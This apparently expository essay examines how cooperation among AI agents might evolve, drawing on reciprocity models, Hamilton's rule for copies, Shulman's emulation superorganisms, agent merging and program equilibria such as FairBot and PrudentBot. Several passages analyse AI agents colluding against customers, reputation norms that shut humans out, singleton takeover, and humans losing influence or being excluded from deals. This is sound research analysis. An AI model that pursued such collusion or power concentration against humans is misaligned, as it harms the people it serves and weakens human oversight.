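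A member compares the loss of 1 from acting with the penalty of 2 for not acting. The act's effect on others plays no part in this comparison, which would be the same if the act fed a hungry neighbour or robbed a stranger.

The custom depends on monitoring. If people who skip the walk have only a 40% chance of being caught, the expected penalty is 0.8, which is less than the cost of walking, and the custom dies out. If they are certain to be caught, it survives. Better monitoring would preserve a useful custom in the same way.

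In these models, whether punishment sustains cooperation also depends on who may punish whom. García and Traulsen compare versions of a game in which members of a group can contribute to a common fund, keep their money, or stay out and take a small guaranteed payoff. When only contributors can punish, and only those who fail to contribute, cooperation backed by punishment does well. When everyone can punish everyone, including people who stayed out, cooperation collapses. In experiments, some people do punish cooperators, which the first version rules out.

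### Which outcomes selection picks

Competition between groups is one way a better custom might replace a stable but wasteful one. A group whose members each lose 1 unit of payoff a day by walking round a tree will grow more slowly than a group without the custom, other things being equal. This favours customs that benefit the group, which could include robbing outsiders.

The most optimistic recent result, from *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026), concerns competition within a single population. The simulated individuals remember the last one or two rounds, sometimes copy a more successful individual, and sometimes switch to a random new strategy (mutation). In populations of 100 with little mutation, payoffs stayed low in many donation games. In populations of 1,000 with a 1% chance of mutation per individual at each step, cooperation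 took over. In populations of 1,000 and 10,000, it reached high levels even when helpers gave up 99.7% of what recipients gained.

Cooperation usually ends when reciprocators drift into being too lenient. In a large population, frequent mutation slows this drift by maintaining a diverse community of reciprocators. It also shortens spells of defection by supplying the tit-for-tat-like strategies that can end them. In one set of runs with 1,000 individuals, the population cooperated nearly all the time when the mutation rate was between 0.5% and 5%. Above 5%, mutation overwhelmed selection. Below 0.01%, the population spent more time defecting than cooperating.

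This does not contradict García and van Veelen, who saw cycles at a mutation rate of 0.01% and had argued that what matters is how new strategies arise. But Nowak's conditions also favour cooperation in other ways. Most of his games never end, which amounts to setting w at 1. His mutations also tend to produce strategies that almost always or almost never cooperate in a given situation, and the process works much less well without this bias.

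Longer memory helped in some of his games. In the Snowdrift game, each player does best by doing the opposite of the other, and the pair often does best by taking turns. Individuals who remembered one round often got stuck in inefficient patterns, while those who remembered two rounds found the best one. So longer memory can help players reach better outcomes as well as widen the range of possible outcomes.

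*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) studies agents that learn individually, estimating the value of each action from experience and occasionally trying one at random. For such agents, tit-for-tat is not an equilibrium of the repeated donation game. In the one-shot game, however, they can keep cooperating if they start out optimistic enough and explore little enough. With b/c = 3, this cooperation disappears if they explore more than about 42% of the time.

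### Agents with long memories and good records

Millidge expects AIs to have long memories and good monitoring, which would raise w and q and so make cooperation easier to sustain. These abilities would also have kept Ann in her unfair arrangement with Bob and kept everyone walking round the tree.

Shared records would solve the problem Hilbe and colleagues identified if the records were accurate and all agents read them in the same way. Faked entries could prevent this. In simulations mentioned in *A unified framework of direct and indirect reciprocity* (Schmid, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2021), players can fake reputations, and they tend to ignore outside information once it becomes unreliable.

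Accurate records would not determine which norm the AIs adopt. Suppose that a community of AIs uses stern judging and gives all humans a bad rating, perhaps because humans rarely return favours. An AI that helped a human would lose its own good rating. With b = 3 and c = 1, it would lose 1 by helping and then miss out on 3 each time another AI refused to help it. The AIs could cooperate almost perfectly with one another while the same reputation system discouraged them from helping humans.

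Nowak's result gives some reason to expect large populations of AI agents to reach efficient outcomes, but "efficient" here means that the players get the highest average payoff. Two pricing agents that keep prices high for each other's benefit are cooperating in this sense, at their customers' expense. The result also requires variety, and AI agents might have little of it if most were instances of a few models. *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2018) studied 164 strategies in evolving populations. The strategies that best resisted invasion used a "handshake", an opening sequence of moves by which they recognised their own kind, so selection for resisting invasion favoured cooperation restricted to their own kind.

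Developers have some control over the strategies that such populations start with. They could release agents that already forgive mistakes, treat outsiders as members in good standing and refuse to enforce pointless or harmful rules. García and Traulsen distinguish this design problem from the question of how cooperation emerges among agents that all learn in the same way. A designed agent must interact with agents from other developers, whose algorithms will probably never be fully transparent. Its designer can test it against known strategies, but mutation or a competitor may introduce one that nobody thought to test.

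## What copying and merging do to cooperation

Strategies that used a handshake to recognise their own kind did well because they cooperated only with copies of themselves. An AI agent could meet thousands of exact copies of itself, whereas few animals ever meet one.

### Hamilton's rule when the partner is a copy

Under Hamilton's rule, a trait for helping others spreads when rb > c, where r is relatedness, b is what the recipient gains and c is what the helper loses. An exact copy is certain to carry the trait, so r = 1 and the condition becomes b > c. Giving up 100 units so that a copy gains 101 is enough, whereas a full brother would have to gain more than 200. The copies don't need to remember one another, have reputations or face the threat of punishment.

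Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, tested the rule on groups of eight simulated robots that pushed food items to a wall. A robot could keep the reward for an item (c) or share it, in which case the other seven robots split a reward of b. A neural network controlled each robot, and robots with higher scores passed on more of their connection settings. The experimenters let 20 populations evolve for 500 generations under each combination of five values of relatedness (r) and five values of c/b. Sharing became common whenever r was greater than c/b, and rare whenever r was smaller.

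The experimenters cloned robots to set r, the chance that two randomly chosen members of a group are clones of each other. In a group of seven clones and one stranger, r is 7/8 × 6/7 = 0.75. If an operator built a team of AI agents this way, selection would favor cooperation at a benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) of 3, because the threshold, 1/r, is 1.33. In a team with three copies of one agent, three of another and two of a third, r is 0.25 and the threshold is 4, so selection would not favor cooperation at the same ratio.

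The experimenters fixed b and c for the robots, so one robot's help was worth the same whatever the others did. In a real organisation, the value of help often depends on who else is helping, and the simple rule may then be less accurate. But the basic result has also appeared in *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, where robots that always worked with a clone evolved to help it, while robots with random partners helped less often than they would have by chance.

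These robots had networks of a dozen or so artificial neurons, so their cooperation is no evidence that copies would develop anything like affection.

### What drives copies apart

Identical instances of an agent may come to behave differently if they learn from their work, for example if one spends a year negotiating contracts and another spends it writing software. Retraining can separate them faster, since a developer may adapt one instance for a customer who rewards teamwork and another for a customer who rewards individual results. But r falls only if the instances come to differ in their disposition to help, so two instances with very different skills could still have r = 1.

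Whether copies cooperate can also depend on whether their goal refers to "me". If an agent wants as many paperclips as possible, its copy wants the same thing, and neither minds which of them gets the resources. If an agent wants money for itself, its copy wants money for *itself*, so the two are rivals once they separate. Their code is identical, so r is still 1, but they have no motive to help each other. High relatedness means that a helpful disposition would spread if it appeared, but it doesn't cause one to appear.

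However, an agent that knows it will be copied has a reason to change such a goal. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) imagines an individual, A, who makes two copies, B and C, and cares equally about both. If B can give up 1 unit of benefit so that C gains 3, A wants B to do it, because the two copies together gain 2. A therefore does best by making B and C care about each other as much as about themselves.

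Even now, some people might not object much to dying if a recent copy lived on, because they think a person can survive as a copy. Shulman cites the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued that what matters in survival is psychological continuity rather than personal identity. In a survey about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere, more than a third of philosophers thought that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies.

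### Selection between teams

Groups can also favour cooperation when their members are not all copies. The Price equation, which the geneticist George Price derived, separates selection between groups from selection within them. For groups that start at the same size, it is

G × ΔP = Cov(g, p) + Ave(g × Δp)

Here p is a group's starting share of cooperators, g is its final size, and Δp is the change in that share. G is the average final size, and ΔP is the change in the share of cooperators across the whole population. Cov(g, p) is positive if groups with more cooperators grow larger. The average on the right is negative if defectors outbreed cooperators within each group. Cooperation spreads if the first term outweighs the second.

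Shou (2015), in *Acknowledging selection at sub-organismal levels resolves controversy on pro-cooperation mechanisms*, gives an example with two groups of six. Without help, a defector has two offspring and a cooperator has one. Each cooperator enables every other member of its group to have one more. The first group starts with one cooperator, who has one offspring, and five defectors, who have three each. It grows to 16, and its share of cooperators falls from 1/6 to 1/16. The second group starts with five cooperators, who have five offspring each, and one defector, who has seven. It grows to 32, and its share of cooperators falls from 5/6 to 25/32.

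So cooperators lose ground in both groups. Yet there were 6 cooperators among 12 individuals, and there are now 26 among 48, so their overall share has risen from 50% to 54%. They gained because the group with more of them grew twice as large. Under the same rules, the result is very different if the six cooperators are spread evenly or kept together:

| Cooperators in each group at the start | Between-group term | Within-group term | Overall share afterwards |
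|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 0 | −3 | 37.5% |
| 1 and 5 | +2.67 | −1.67 | 54.2% |
| 0 and 6 | +6 | 0 | 75% |

Dividing the sum of the two terms by the average final size, 24, gives the change in the overall share. In the second row, for example, the change is 1/24, or about 4 percentage points.

If the groups in the second row stayed separate, defectors would keep gaining in both, and the difference between the groups would not last. Shou explains that population bottlenecks can restore it. If each new group descends from a single founder, it consists entirely of cooperators or entirely of defectors, as in the last row. According to *Bottleneck size drives the evolution of cooperative traits*, narrow bottlenecks stabilise cooperation in laboratory microbes because they purge variants that do not cooperate.

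Copying whole teams would have a more direct effect. Suppose an operator runs the two teams from Shou's example but, instead of letting individuals multiply, copies each team in proportion to its output of 16 or 32. The better team then gets two copies for every copy of the other. Each copy has the same members as the original, so the mix within teams doesn't change and the negative term disappears. The overall share of cooperators rises to 61% in one step, compared with 54% when individuals multiply. If the operator keeps copying teams this way, the share approaches 5/6 but never passes it, because every copy of the better team includes its one defector.

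In *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay he developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, Dwarkesh Patel suggests that AI companies could copy an entire successful team and assign it to a thousand projects. He quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who asked why the best corporations don't clone themselves and take over every market, and answered that corporations consist of people, who can't be copied. Patel thinks AI companies would not have this limit, though he is only 25% sure that his essay roughly describes how they will work.

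The benefit disappears if operators copy whichever individual agents score best. In Shou's better group, the defector had seven offspring and each cooperator had five, so copying by individual score would favour the defector. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated 512 users whose AI assistants had either a selfish or a collective attitude. Users tended to copy the setup of others whose assistants earned more. When the assistants played in large groups, the population moved towards mostly selfish assistants and low total payoffs.

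Larger random groups differ less from one another. If half a population cooperates, the share of cooperators in random groups of four has a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. In groups of 64, it is about 6 points, which leaves little variation for selection between groups to act on.

### Shulman's superorganisms

Shulman's paper concerns whole brain emulations, software that imitates particular human brains closely enough to do their work. He argues that competition would favour superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. Emulations do not exist yet, but he applies the argument to intelligent software in general in the abstract of his talk that January, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*.

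Much of these emulations' advantage comes from their willingness to be deleted. People do their best work only when they are rested and interested. An emulation could save its state at such a moment, and its operator could start a copy from that state for each short task and delete it afterwards, freeing the hardware for another fresh copy. Shulman thinks this might multiply output several times for tasks that take less than an hour. An operator could also try different teaching methods or software changes on thousands of copies, then keep the best and delete the rest. Emulations that cared mainly about their own survival would try to escape this treatment.

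Deletion also helps to produce workers with trusted motives. An operator could run copies of one saved emulation through staged situations and inspect the software until its loyalties were clear. Other copies from the same saved state would start with the same loyalties. Experience might change those loyalties, but members of a superorganism could agree to be deleted and replaced before that happened.

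In a competitive market, people would make more emulations until wages fell to the cost of running the hardware. A small advantage could then decide which emulations survive. Suppose an hour of hardware time lets an independent emulation do work worth 1.00 and a member of a superorganism do work worth 1.20. Superorganisms can bid the price of an hour up to 1.10 and still profit, but independent emulations then can't earn enough to keep running.

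Superorganisms could also limit how many copies they make, and so keep the price of their work high without needing courts to prevent piracy. A country that banned them might fall behind one that allowed them, perhaps within weeks if economies grew as fast as Shulman thinks possible.

In his starkest example, two military powers could each destroy the other completely in a surprise attack, but retaliation would destroy 90% of the attacker's population. Individuals who care about their own survival would face a 90% chance of death if their side attacked. A superorganism could replace its lost members with new copies once it had built more hardware, so the loss would be no worse than its everyday deletions. This is an extreme form of parochial altruism, in which members' complete willingness to sacrifice themselves for the group makes it easier to destroy everyone outside it.

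Shulman argues that a superorganism could staff an army, a police force and a bureaucracy with copies that never change their minds, and could even assign a copy to watch each resident. That would make it easier to establish a singleton, whose values might be terrible and permanent.

But the same abilities could help prevent the unrestrained competition that Bostrom feared. Two rival states, each run by its own superorganism, could enforce a treaty through joint inspection teams with members from both. The inspectors would work inside a tamper-proof program, send only short public messages, and regularly return to an earlier saved state, so neither side would have to worry about them leaking its secrets. Enough such agreements could together form a singleton that the participants had chosen. Shulman concludes that people should select and shape the first emulations carefully, because their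 values might last.

### Hanson's reply

The economist Robin Hanson, who had written about emulations since 1994, replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He accepts that creatures with the same values can coordinate better, but thinks this advantage may be small and the disadvantages of keeping values the same may be large. Values tend to be strongly shared within a brain or a team, and much more weakly shared across a species or a nation.

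Two agents with identical values can still coordinate badly, for example because they know different things. A designer also may not be able to copy values from one mind to another, since values may not be compact or separate from the rest of the mind. When the parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances, their values may change too, and finding and correcting the differences could take a lot of resources.

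Hanson also thinks that replacing every worker with copies of a single saved mind would slow innovation. Copies that do different jobs learn different things, and there may be no easy way to combine what they have learned. The mind that does best on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist. If a generalist produces 8 units an hour at either of two jobs and a specialist produces 10, then two generalists produce 16 an hour and two specialists produce 20. The specialists may need contracts and supervision if their values have drifted apart, but they are still the better choice unless this uses up more than a fifth of their output.

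Hanson argues that contracts, property rights and trade could provide most of the gains that Shulman attributes to self-sacrifice. Farmers have long had to produce enough food from their land or starve, without anyone making them loyal to a superorganism. An emulation could agree before its creation to end its life when it could no longer pay for hardware. Society would need property rights anyway to prevent theft between unrelated emulations, and extending them to copies of the same emulation would cost little. He concludes that emulations might form somewhat larger organisations than people do, but not ones that span a civilisation.

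This is a good reply to the economic half of Shulman's argument. It is weaker on war, where no court can enforce a contract not to attack. The examples of species and nations are also less persuasive for software, which can be restored to an earlier state every day, unlike the members of a species or nation.

Patel's essay suggests how a company might have both specialists and common values. He imagines a central AI that sends out specialised copies and then absorbs what they learn, through summaries or direct changes to its weights. But he does not think one company would necessarily take over the whole economy, because a firm's internal plans need an outside test, which profits and losses provide. A firm that grew too large might lose touch with what its customers wanted.

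One reader of Hanson's post pointed out that a group whose members all believed that the individual comes first would share values but make a poor superorganism. The members need to put the group ahead of themselves, but they do not need to agree about anything else.

### Bodies and cancer

Multicellular bodies are among the most successful superorganisms. Trillions of human cells divide only when they receive the right signals, and many die when signalled to. *Multicellularity in animals* (Howe, Rink and colleagues, 2022) describes two features that usually explain this restraint. An animal typically grows from a single cell, so its cells are clones. And most cells, such as those of the liver, have no descendants in the next generation, which comes only from the egg and sperm lineages. A liver cell that multiplied selfishly would gain no lasting advantage, because its descendants would die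 with the body. Yet many multicellular organisms thrive without either feature, so there must be other ways to limit conflict between cells.

In *Experimental evolution reveals that high relatedness protects multicellular cooperation from cheaters* (Bastiaans et al., 2016), biologists tested the effect of lower relatedness by growing a fungus for 31 generations. In eight lines, young colonies could fuse and mix their nuclei, which made the nuclei in each colony less closely related. In eight others, a mutation prevented fusion. Cheating variants, which reproduce more at the expense of the colony's total output, succeeded by fusing with cooperative ones.

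*Parallel evolution of the G protein-coupled receptor GrlG* describes a similar result in social amoebae, single cells that gather to form a structure for spreading spores. Many lineages that evolved under low relatedness could no longer build the structure by themselves. Of the small number tested, 75% could exploit their ancestors, and total spore production fell as these lineages became more common.

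Cancer shows that cooperation can break down even when relatedness is high. A body's cells start as almost exact copies, but they accumulate mutations as they divide, and a mutant that ignores the signal to stop dividing leaves more descendants than its neighbours. This is selection within a group, which the second term of the Price equation can describe. Maley, Boddy and colleagues (2025), in *Multicellular cooperation and the hallmarks of cancer*, report that complex multicellular life has evolved at least ten times and that all its lineages have cancer or something like it. They also note that cooperating cancer cells can travel through the body in clusters, which seems to help them form new tumours.

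A similar breakdown could occur in the super-minds that Millidge imagines if a member began to spend the group's resources on copying itself. Suppose one copy in a million acquires such a defect, and its lineage grows 10% faster per copying cycle than the others. After 145 cycles, the lineage will make up half the population. If the group instead deletes every copy and restarts from a saved state every 50 cycles, the lineage never exceeds about 117 copies in a million.

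Restarting from a saved state is a bottleneck, like an animal's growth from a single fertilised egg. But a bottleneck also passes any flaw in the founder to every descendant. Competition counters this among animals, because a body that grows from a defective egg does worse than other bodies. A superorganism with many rivals would face similar competition, but a singleton would have no rivals. With only one group, the between-group covariance term in the Price equation is zero, so selection could act only within the group, where it favours whatever copies itself fastest. The group's cooperation would then depend entirely on its own checks.

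### Merging two goals into one agent

Agents with different goals could remove the conflict between them by merging. They need a rule for what the new agent should do when their goals compete, and the usual starting point is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, explain it in terms of Pareto-optimal policies, those that nobody can improve for one party without making things worse for another. If the parties have the same beliefs, a policy is Pareto-optimal when it maximises a weighted sum of their goals,

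w₁U₁ + w₂U₂

where U₁ and U₂ measure how well an outcome satisfies each party, and the weights w₁ and w₂ are fixed and add up to 1.

Suppose the weights are 0.99 and 0.01, and the new agent has to divide some resources between the two goals. The split depends on how much each party values additional resources, so it may not be 99 to 1.

With logarithmic utility, each doubling of resources is worth the same amount. The agent maximises 0.99 ln x + 0.01 ln(1 − x), which is greatest when the last unit spent on each goal adds equally to the sum:

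0.99/x = 0.01/(1 − x)

The solution is x = 0.99, so the resources are split 99 to 1. The second party's goal has a tiny weight, but it has so few resources that a small amount more would advance it a lot.

With linear utility, each additional unit is worth as much as the last. The agent maximises 0.99x + 0.01(1 − x) = 0.01 + 0.98x, which grows steadily with x, so the first goal gets everything. Weights of 0.51 and 0.49 would have the same result. Utility equal to the square root of resources gives a result in between:

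| Both parties' utility | Stronger party's share | Weaker party's share |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of resources | 99% | 1% |
| Square root of resources | 99.99% | 0.01% |
| Proportional to resources | 100% | 0% |

A paperclip-maker might well have linear utility, since it would value the trillionth paperclip as much as the first. If it were the weaker party, it would have no reason to accept a merger on these terms. It could insist on a contract that guaranteed it 1% of the resources, or on a lottery that gave it a 1% chance of everything, which it would value equally. Critch and Russell allow for such lotteries, in which the merged agent picks a policy at random at the start and keeps to it.

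### Where the weights come from

The theorem does not determine the weights. Bargaining parties will compare any offer with what they could get without a deal, so they may not agree to the equal weights that a moral philosopher might want.

Suppose two AIs with linear utility could fight over resources worth 1. The stronger would win 99 times out of 100, and the fight would destroy a fifth of the resources. Fighting is worth 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.792 to the stronger and 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008 to the weaker, so both would prefer any settlement that gives the weaker one between 0.008 and 0.208. The more damage a fight would do, the more the weaker party can hope to get. A party that was sure to lose and could do no damage would get only what the other chose to give it, which could be nothing. Humans facing far more capable AIs may be in that position.

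Differences in belief can shift the weights after the merger. In an example from Critch and Russell, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, while Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this policy in advance, though one of them will end up with nothing.

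Critch and Russell prove that a Pareto-optimal agent has to settle bets this way, by multiplying each party's weight by the probability that party had assigned to what the agent then observes. In the example, equal weights become 0.9 to 0.1 after the robot sees a red cake.

The effect can build up quickly. Suppose two parties start with equal weights, and one assigns a probability of 0.9 to each of ten events that then occur, while the other assigns 0.6. Each event multiplies the ratio of the first party's weight to the second's by 1.5, so after all ten the first party has about 98% of the total. If humans and AIs merged their interests in a single system on these terms, and the AIs made better predictions, humans could lose nearly all their influence without anyone breaking the agreement. However, the theorem assumes that the parties already know one another's beliefs and still disagree.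 Humans who expected the AIs to predict better would have reason to adopt the AIs' beliefs before merging, which would keep the weights fixed.

Merging could still be much better than competing. Critch did the research mainly to help countries share a powerful AI system instead of racing to build their own, because a race would leave each country less time to make its system safe.

### After the merger

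Reciprocity requires a partner who can stop helping, reputation requires others who can refuse to deal with a cheat, and selection between groups requires more than one group. If all powerful agents merged into one, none of these mechanisms would affect it. The new agent would keep serving its founders' goals because they had built it to, and competition would no longer reward or punish it for how it treated anyone else. Millidge hopes that super-minds would attract members by having widely appealing values, but super-minds would not need to appeal to agents too weak to matter to them.

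Outsiders could still benefit if one of the founders cared about them. Suppose a founder with a weight of 0.2 gives 5% of its concern to humans, who had no part in the bargain, and every goal has logarithmic utility. Humans then have a weight of 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 in the merged agent and receive 1% of its resources. With linear utility they would receive nothing, because the merged agent would give all its resources to the goal with the largest weight.

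If kindness towards the weak evolved among competing agents, it would have to do so before they merged, and be strong enough in at least one powerful founder to survive the negotiations. Each founder would also have to be sure that the new agent had the agreed weights and that no other founder had secretly kept a copy of its old self.

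## What being able to verify one another does to cooperation

Verification, which founders need before they merge, could also help agents that stay separate to cooperate. Defecting is the better choice in a single round of the donation game only because neither player can affect the other's choice. If each player can read in advance how the other will decide, then the way one player decides can affect what the other chooses.

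### Programs that read one another

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, imagined players who write computer programs to choose their moves for them. Each program can read the text of the others. His simplest program cooperates if the other player's program has exactly the same text as its own, and otherwise defects.

With b = 3 and c = 1, two people who submit this program get 2 each. If one submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the person who switched gets 0 at best. Neither gains by switching, so the two programs form a program equilibrium, a stable outcome among programs that choose their moves after reading one another's source code. The players meet only once and need no reputations. But Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that two programs that always defect are also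 in equilibrium. Readable code therefore makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call the program CliqueBot and consider it too brittle. Two CliqueBots that differ by a single character defect against each other, and Barasz and colleagues compare a population of them to a war between incompatible cliques. If ten companies each wrote their own version and all ten were equally common, agents meeting at random would cooperate only one time in ten. A list of approved programs would help, but somebody would have to draw it up in advance and revise it whenever a program changed.

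### FairBot and Löb's theorem

Their alternative, FairBot, searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent, however it is written, will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot, because it never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

When two FairBots meet, each will cooperate only if it can prove that the other will. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study a version that searches only for proofs up to a fixed length. Two copies of this program cooperate if the length limit is high enough. The search looks circular, however, and when they described it to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members, around 95% predicted that it would fail and the programs would defect.

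The explanation is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It concerns proof systems that can make statements about their own proofs. If such a system can prove "if this claim has a proof, then it is true", it can prove the claim itself. Applied to two FairBots, the argument goes like this:

1. If there is a proof that the first FairBot cooperates, the second will find it and cooperate. The same is true the other way round.
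2. A proof that both cooperate includes a proof about each of them. So if there is a proof that both cooperate, both will.
3. The system can prove step 2, because it follows from the programs' source code.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove that both cooperate.
5. Each FairBot finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and cooperates.

Step 4 uses a sentence that refers to itself: "If this sentence has a proof, the programs will cooperate." Suppose the sentence has a proof. The system can then prove both the sentence and the fact that it has a proof, and together these prove that the programs will cooperate. By step 2, they then cooperate. So if the sentence has a proof, the programs will cooperate, which is the sentence itself. This argument therefore proves the sentence, and because the sentence has a proof, the programs cooperate.

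Unlike CliqueBots, FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages. But FairBot also cooperates with programs that cooperate with everybody, even though it could earn 3 instead of 2 by defecting against them.

### PrudentBot

Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove two things: that the opponent will cooperate with it, and that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. FairBot passes both tests, and so does another PrudentBot. An unconditional cooperator fails the second. With b = 3 and c = 1, the program in each row earns these payoffs:

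| | Against an unconditional cooperator | Against a constant defector | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Constant defector | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FairBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

One defence of PrudentBot's behaviour uses the example of a cold virus. The virus "cooperates" with its host by not mutating into something worse, but nobody feels obliged to repay it by infecting friends. The example works because a virus has no interests that most people care about. PrudentBot would treat a generous person the same way, because it tests only how its opponent's moves depend on other programs.

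PrudentBot also makes cooperation more secure by exploiting unconditional cooperators. FairBot has the weakness that García and van Veelen found in tit-for-tat: unconditional cooperators can become common by chance, and once they exceed two thirds of the population, defectors can invade. PrudentBots avoid this because they earn more than unconditional cooperators and drive them out, which Critch and colleagues suggest would make it harder for constant defectors to survive. Verification could thus protect cooperation by putting unconditional cooperators at a disadvantage.

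### Programs that surprise their designers

The mirror image of FairBot cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Critch and colleagues note that it seems nicer than FairBot, because it never defects against a program that cooperates with it. Yet two such programs defect against each other if their search limits are high enough. Löb's theorem applies as before, but here it yields a proof that both will defect. With a very low limit, such as ten characters, the program cannot write down a proof that a program that always defects will defect, so it cooperates and loses 1.

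The mirror program also does badly against FairBot. Duclaux and colleagues proved, for their own proof system, that FairBot defects while the mirror program cooperates, whatever the search limit. This answered a question Critch and colleagues had left open.

Another program defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent will defect". Critch and colleagues expected it to cooperate with an unconditional cooperator, but Duclaux and colleagues showed that it defects against everybody if its search limit is large enough. In logic, "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false, so a proof that the program will defect also proves "if I cooperate, my opponent will defect", whoever the opponent is. Finding such a proof would make the program defect, and Löb's theorem guarantees that it therefore does.

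Barasz and colleagues analysed PrudentBot as if it could search for proofs of any length, but a real PrudentBot would have a limit on their length. To cooperate with a copy of itself, it would have to prove that the copy's search for a proof about a defector would fail, and that proof may be longer than the limit allows. Duclaux and colleagues find that whether two such PrudentBots cooperate depends on an open problem in logic.

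### Running the other program

In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposed a program that needs no proofs. It cooperates with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's simulated move.

When two copies meet, the first simulates the second, which may simulate the first, and so on until one run cooperates outright. Each earlier run then copies that choice, so both copies cooperate. If the chance of cooperating outright, ε, is 0.05, the chain has 20 runs on average. Against a constant defector, the program cooperates 5% of the time, so it loses 0.05 on average.

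Oesterheld compares this program to tit-for-tat, and the likeness extends to the condition for cooperation. If the opponent cooperates with probability p, the program cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p. An opponent that becomes more willing to cooperate pays c for each unit of extra probability and gets back (1 − ε)b, so cooperating is worthwhile if

b/c > 1/(1 − ε)

This is Nowak's rule for direct reciprocity with 1 − ε in place of w, the probability of another round. At ε = 0.05 the threshold benefit-to-cost ratio is only about 1.05, even though the players meet once.

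*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) notes that simulation can be used against programs that are hard to interpret, since it only has to run them. But with three players, the number of simulations can grow without end. If each program simulates both of the others, every simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average, which is 1.9 at ε = 0.05. Even with two players, simulation cannot sustain every outcome that programs can sustain by reading one another's code.

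### A folk theorem for programs

Tennenholtz proved that a program equilibrium can produce any outcome the players' strategies allow, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure if all the others tried to minimize its payoff. Many of these outcomes are clearly unfair. The result is the folk theorem for repeated games applied to a single round.

His proof uses one program that everybody submits, which contains an agreed plan and a punishment for each player. If all the submitted programs match, each player carries out its part of the plan. If one player submits a different program, the others hold that player to the lowest payoff they can force on it.

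In the donation game, nobody can force a player's payoff below 0. So Ann and Bob can submit programs that commit them to their unfair bargain from the repeated game, in which Ann always helps and Bob helps half the time. With readable programs, the bargain no longer depends on another round being likely enough, and it holds even if they never meet again.

Outcomes can be much worse if players can harm each other. Suppose Bob can also attack Ann, which would lower his payoff by 0.5 and hers by 4. He submits a program that attacks unless Ann's program helps him without getting help in return. Helping lowers her payoff by only 1, so she does better by helping. If she couldn't read his program, she might doubt that he would give up 0.5 for an attack that gained him nothing. Once she has read it, she knows he will attack if she refuses, so she helps and he never has to attack.

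Ann could protect herself with a program that ignores threats, provided that Bob reads it before he writes his own, because he would then gain nothing by threatening her. The advantage therefore goes to whoever can commit first and show the other side that they have. Millidge suggests that AIs able to read one another's minds would be extremely cooperative, but that ability would also make their threats more believable.

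Kalai and colleagues extended the theorem to commitments in general, as Fortnow describes in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (2008). Fortnow adds a model in which a program's payoff shrinks the longer it computes.

### Three agents and one prize

Barasz and colleagues ask how three agents that could read one another's code would divide a prize. Suppose three AIs, A, B and C, each propose a way to divide a prize of 300. If at least two propose the same division, it takes effect. Otherwise, nobody gets anything.

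If the agents cannot commit themselves, no division is stable. The two agents with the smallest shares always have at most 200 between them, so they would gain by taking all 300 together. If A and B agree to take 150 each, C can offer A 200 and keep 100. B can then offer C 150, which leaves A with nothing and a reason to make the next offer.

The bidding can end if the agents can read each other's programs. A and B each submit a program that chooses a split of 150 for A, 150 for B and nothing for C, provided the other's program does the same. Once both programs are submitted, no offer from C can change either vote. A and B exclude C without any grudge, because they gain nothing by including it.

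An equal split could be just as stable. Any two of the agents can outvote the third, so no agent can guarantee itself more than 0. By Tennenholtz's theorem, every possible division is then a program equilibrium, including 100 each and all 300 for one agent.

One fair-minded agent would not be enough to ensure an equal split. If A refused any division that left somebody with nothing, B and C could exclude A and take 150 each. Two fair-minded agents could impose the equal split, but each would get 50 less than if they had left out the third.

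C would be in an even weaker position if it were a human whose promises nobody could check. Suppose that A has read B's program and is certain of getting 150 from B, but thinks there is only a 70% chance that C will keep its word. If A gets nothing when C breaks its promise, C has to offer more than 150/0.7 ≈ 214 to be the better partner. If the chance were below 50%, even offering the whole 300 would not be enough. The human could let a readable program vote on their behalf, but would then have to trust that program.

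### How much agents need to see

Real agents may learn only part of one another's code. Duclaux and colleagues simulated this with eight short programs and the same payoffs as the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1. Each program received a signal about which program it was facing, and programs that earned more became more common. A transparency of 0 meant that the signal gave no information, and 1 meant that it identified the opponent exactly.

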